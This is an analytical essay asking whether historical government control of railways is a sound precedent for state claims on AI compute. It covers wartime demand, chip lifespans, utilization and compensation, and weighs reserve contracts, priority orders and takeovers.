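A few writers use railways as a precedent for government control. According to Claw Times, The Atlantic mentions Wilson's railroad takeover as a precedent for nationalizing AI. However, Wilson rented the railroads and later returned them. TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026) summarizes a newsletter by Tyler Cosgrove, who ranks government interventions from small shareholdings to full state operation. Cosgrove distinguishes interventions for national security, such as the 1862 act, from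 rescues of failing businesses. This classification is useful, but it does not show that what worked for railroads would work for compute.

### The argument in five premises

A full argument from railways to compute needs five premises:

1. Military need for compute rises suddenly, and delay is costly.
2. Civilian capacity can do military work.
3. The military cannot sensibly own enough for its peak needs.
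4. Ordinary contracts will not deliver the rest in time.
5. State direction will not ruin the capacity it takes.

A reserve contract needs only the first three of the five conditions. A priority order also requires that ordinary contracts be too slow, and a takeover requires all five.

### Does military need rise suddenly?

Ukraine offers the best wartime example. When Russian missiles struck its command infrastructure, the government quickly moved intelligence and targeting data to cloud systems, and operations continued with little disruption, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. If the move had taken a month, commanders might have lost that data when they most needed it.

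But Ukraine mainly needed computers that Russian missiles would not destroy. The institute reports no shortage of capacity on those machines and no displaced civilian customers. Demand also jumped in the war with Iran, though by a rough estimate fewer than 5,000 accelerators could have handled the reported peak. German planners could calculate that an army corps needed about 140 trains, but there is no equivalent figure for compute because the amount a headquarters uses depends on software that changes every few months.

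This uncertainty could be a reason to prepare. During a large cyberattack, for instance, defenders might need AI models to search a great deal of code for flaws within hours. That need would justify access to some capacity at short notice. It would be a much weaker reason to claim compute for training new models, because training takes months even with priority.

### Can civilian machines do military work?

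In some respects compute is easier to convert than a railway. A troop train to Metz needed track that led there, while a request to an AI model can run at any site that has a copy of the model and free accelerators, and operators can redirect it in seconds. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on several years of technical work at a leading AI developer and argues that a competing developer would know at once how to use additional chips, but that moving existing capacity to a new user could still take weeks.

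Classified work is much harder to move. The National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026) reports that for data centers at nine bases, the Army's first preference is secure facilities that can handle classified work, and its second is very large AI sites. The Army would have little reason to make this distinction if ordinary commercial sites served equally well.

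The Pentagon could prepare some commercial data halls in peacetime and use unprepared ones for unclassified work, such as planning routine deliveries. The premise therefore holds for part of the commercial fleet, and more preparation would enlarge that part. Computing jobs can also move between sites, which weakens the case for claiming any particular building. If the work can run at ten sites, the military needs free machines at only one of them.

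Somebody else may have to stop using those machines. A training run saves its progress at intervals, so the developer can pause it and resume from the last saved point. Large training runs already have to cope with interruptions. *GPU Useful Life*, a collection of notes on chip lifetimes, cites eleven months of data from 24,000 of Meta's Nvidia A100 chips. Individual chips rarely failed, but with so many in use, failures happened daily.

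A training team therefore loses little if its run pauses for an hour, though it could lose its lead over a competitor if the pause lasts three months. Pausing a live service cuts off its users immediately unless the service can move to another site. In a short emergency, it makes sense to take machines from training runs first.

### How much should the military own?

Railway track lasts much longer than AI chips. Fortune (2026) reports that companies wrote off the cost of track over 40 to 45 years, whereas large technology companies write off AI hardware over five or six. Even five or six years may be too long. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, estimates that the chips have a useful life of one to three years because of heavy use and rapid obsolescence, though its author invites corrections.

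Some evidence suggests that AI chips last longer. Goedecke notes that in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia made from 2020 to 2024. Google says some of its own AI chips are still fully used after eight years. In 2025 Amazon shortened the life it assumed for some servers in its accounts, while Meta lengthened its estimate, according to the National Law Review. The investor Michael Burry thinks large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, but Fortune (2025) reports that the research firm Alpine Macro considers such fears overstated.

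Part of this disagreement comes from measuring economic life in some cases and physical life in others. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a working chip can become uneconomic when electricity is scarce, because a newer chip earns more from the same power. Physical wear is slower. Compute Law Blog's *Hardware lifecycle, warranty, and retirement for AI data centers* infers from Meta's training of Llama 3 that about 9 percent of the chips would fail each year. At that rate, 57 percent of an unrepaired fleet would still work after six years.

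If chips quickly lose their commercial value, the Pentagon has good reason not to buy enough of them to meet a rare peak in demand. But it could also buy older chips cheaply and keep them as a reserve. Their high power consumption would matter little if they seldom ran.

The reserve would still need a building and a power connection large enough to run every machine at once. The Foreign Policy Research Institute reports that delivery times for electrical transformers have grown from less than a year to more than four years. Owning enough machines for a rare peak is wasteful because an idle reserve would tie up equipment that is harder to replace than the chips.

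### Can the military buy what it needs in time?

A new data center cannot be built in time for a war that starts next week, so the military would have to use existing machines, and it isn't clear how many are free. Tom's Hardware relays an estimate that cloud providers use their AI chips at 60 to 70 percent of capacity, but it could not verify the identity of the Alphabet specialist behind the figure. Meta's 24,000 chips ran at over 80 percent.

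At 65 percent utilization, 100,000 accelerators have as much unused time as 35,000 idle ones. But a provider might not be able to hand 35,000 accelerators to the Pentagon, because some of that time may come in short gaps between jobs and customers may have already paid for some of it.

The Pentagon could offer to pay cloud customers to give up some of their accelerators. Paying $6 an hour instead of $2 for each of 20,000 accelerators would cost an extra $172.8 million over 90 days, or 0.6 percent of the Pentagon's $29.5 billion request for its AI Arsenal. If one cloud provider refused, the Pentagon could try another. A railway company often had a local monopoly, so an army that needed its line could not simply turn to a competitor.

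Persuading customers to release machines takes time, however, and banks and power companies might also be looking for extra compute during a major cyberattack. A priority order settles who has to wait. Ordinary contracts will probably be enough if the military has weeks of warning, but they won't be if it has only hours. A reserve contract signed beforehand, though, could provide the machines as quickly as an order.

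### Would state control ruin what it takes?

When they controlled the railways, the British and American governments kept trains running with most of the existing staff, so data centers might also keep working under state direction. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose dividing the two companies if they fail financially, with national laboratories developing the models and regulated utilities running the computing. Their aim is public benefit rather than defense, and they point out that the United States has long run public supercomputing centers.

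AI developers are probably more fragile than data centers. Jhallard argues that they depend on knowledge that a few researchers carry in their heads and that the government cannot seize. California does not enforce noncompete agreements, so those researchers can leave for a competitor. In jhallard's hypothetical, the government forces a company to remove a model's refusals. Staff work less hard, and three or four important people leave within a month. Investors and customers then leave too, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

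Jhallard presents this scenario, in which every step goes wrong, as a thought experiment rather than a forecast. A brief takeover that left the company's rules alone would give researchers less reason to resign. Jhallard also concedes that AI may automate much of the research, though nobody knows how soon. A company that then depended on fifteen executives would be easier to control than one that depended on 200 researchers.

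The R Street Institute, which opposes government control of AI, worries about political pressure as well as talent. It notes that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A state-run data center could face similar pressure to keep old machines running in a politically important district. So the premise is plausible for a data center under temporary control, but doubtful for a developer that the government forces to change its models.

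### The same government takes over a railway and a data center

Suppose that at midnight a government takes over a double-track trunk railway and a data center with 100,000 accelerators. The existing staff stay. The railway can run fifty trains a day, and the army wants thirty of them. At the data center, a developer is training a model on 60,000 accelerators. Live services use the other 40,000, with half of those serving foreign customers. The military wants 20,000 accelerators for classified work. Nobody has prepared a plan for either the railway or the data center.

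| | Railway | Data center |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Crews can clear the line, but wagons and troops are in the wrong places | Staff can free 20,000 accelerators within hours, but only for unclassified work |
| Day 30 | Thirty troop trains run each day, and much of the freight waits | Some classified work may have begun, and foreign customers have left |
| Day 300 | The track is as useful as before, but engines and wagons need repair | The chips still work, but most competitors have newer ones |

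On the first morning, the data center may be closer to ready than the railway, because its staff can pause a third of the training run while the railway still has to collect hundreds of wagons. But the government has taken over only the building and the chips, so it still needs an AI model, technicians with security clearance and a secure connection. Without a plan, neither the army nor the military's computer specialists can do much of what they intended that day.

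By day thirty, the developer has done only twenty days' worth of training. The foreign customers have moved their services abroad because they do not want the American military running the building. Their departure leaves 20,000 accelerators idle and costs the data center $960,000 a day in rent, at $2 an hour each. The government could offer these accelerators to the developer, which would bring the training run back to full speed if the developer still trusted the site enough to stay. By contrast, few of the railway's customers can leave, because a mine or steelworks cannot easily move to another line.

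At the failure rate implied by Meta's experience, about 7,500 accelerators would have failed by day 300 and would be out of service unless staff had replaced them. Industry growth matters more. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace it would grow about 2.2-fold in 300 days, so a site that began with 1 percent of the total would end with less than half a percent. The site could still run the military's original software as fast as on day one, but it would be much less useful for training a leading model.

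Fair compensation would also be harder to calculate for the data center than for a railroad. In 1918 the United States paid railroads their average annual income over three earlier years. If the data center earned $200 million, $600 million and $1.6 billion in the three years before the takeover, that formula would pay its owners $800 million a year, half its latest annual income. The owners would demand a different formula, and the government would have to decide how much of the expected growth to pay for.

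When military control ends, a railway company gets back a worn line and most of its customers, while a data center's owner gets back older chips and may have lost some customers to long contracts elsewhere. A short takeover for a fixed task would do much less harm than a long one meant to keep the government at the forefront of AI.

### The six kinds of claim on compute

The railway record most clearly supports joint planning, which worked in 1914 with both state-owned and private railways. France had suffered without it in 1870. For compute, officials and cloud providers could agree in advance which data halls can take classified work, which jobs stop first and who settles disputes. They would then need to test the plan on real machines.

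The case for buying or reserving capacity rests more on the economics of compute than on railways. Armies owned little of the track they used in war. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes a better precedent from the same period. When the United States needed its own supply of nitrates for explosives, Wilson's government began building a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals on the Tennessee River. Kim uses this history to argue for public oversight of compute and electricity, but the example also supports building secure capacity that the market does not provide. The Pentagon can own machines for its regular classified work and pay for reserve contracts to cover rare peaks.

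Reserved rights are reasonable when a company receives something in return. The western railroads, for example, accepted low government rates in exchange for land and loans. A lease on Army land or a federal loan guarantee could carry a similar duty, as long as that duty was limited. An open-ended duty like the one in Article 47 of the German constitution would make it hard for a cloud provider to promise capacity to anyone else.

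The case for priority orders is good in short emergencies when no reserve contract is in place. Displaced computing jobs can sometimes move to another site, which makes an order less disruptive than it would be on a full railway line. But the railway congestion of 1917 shows why one office has to limit the number of orders. The case is weak for orders that last years, because the Pentagon then has time to buy capacity.

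The railway precedent gives much weaker support to a takeover of data centers. Federal control helped American railroads because freight had to cross many companies' lines. Data centers do not depend on each other in this way for most of their work. A takeover might still be useful if a provider collapsed or refused a lawful order during a war. Taking over an AI developer would also risk losing its researchers.

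The military case for nationalization is the weakest of the six. Prussia did not buy its railways mainly for defense, and an AI company would need constant spending on new chips after the purchase. Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* notes that the government's stake in Intel had grown from about $10 billion to $50 billion by June 2026. That gain benefits taxpayers, but it does not give the Pentagon any more compute.
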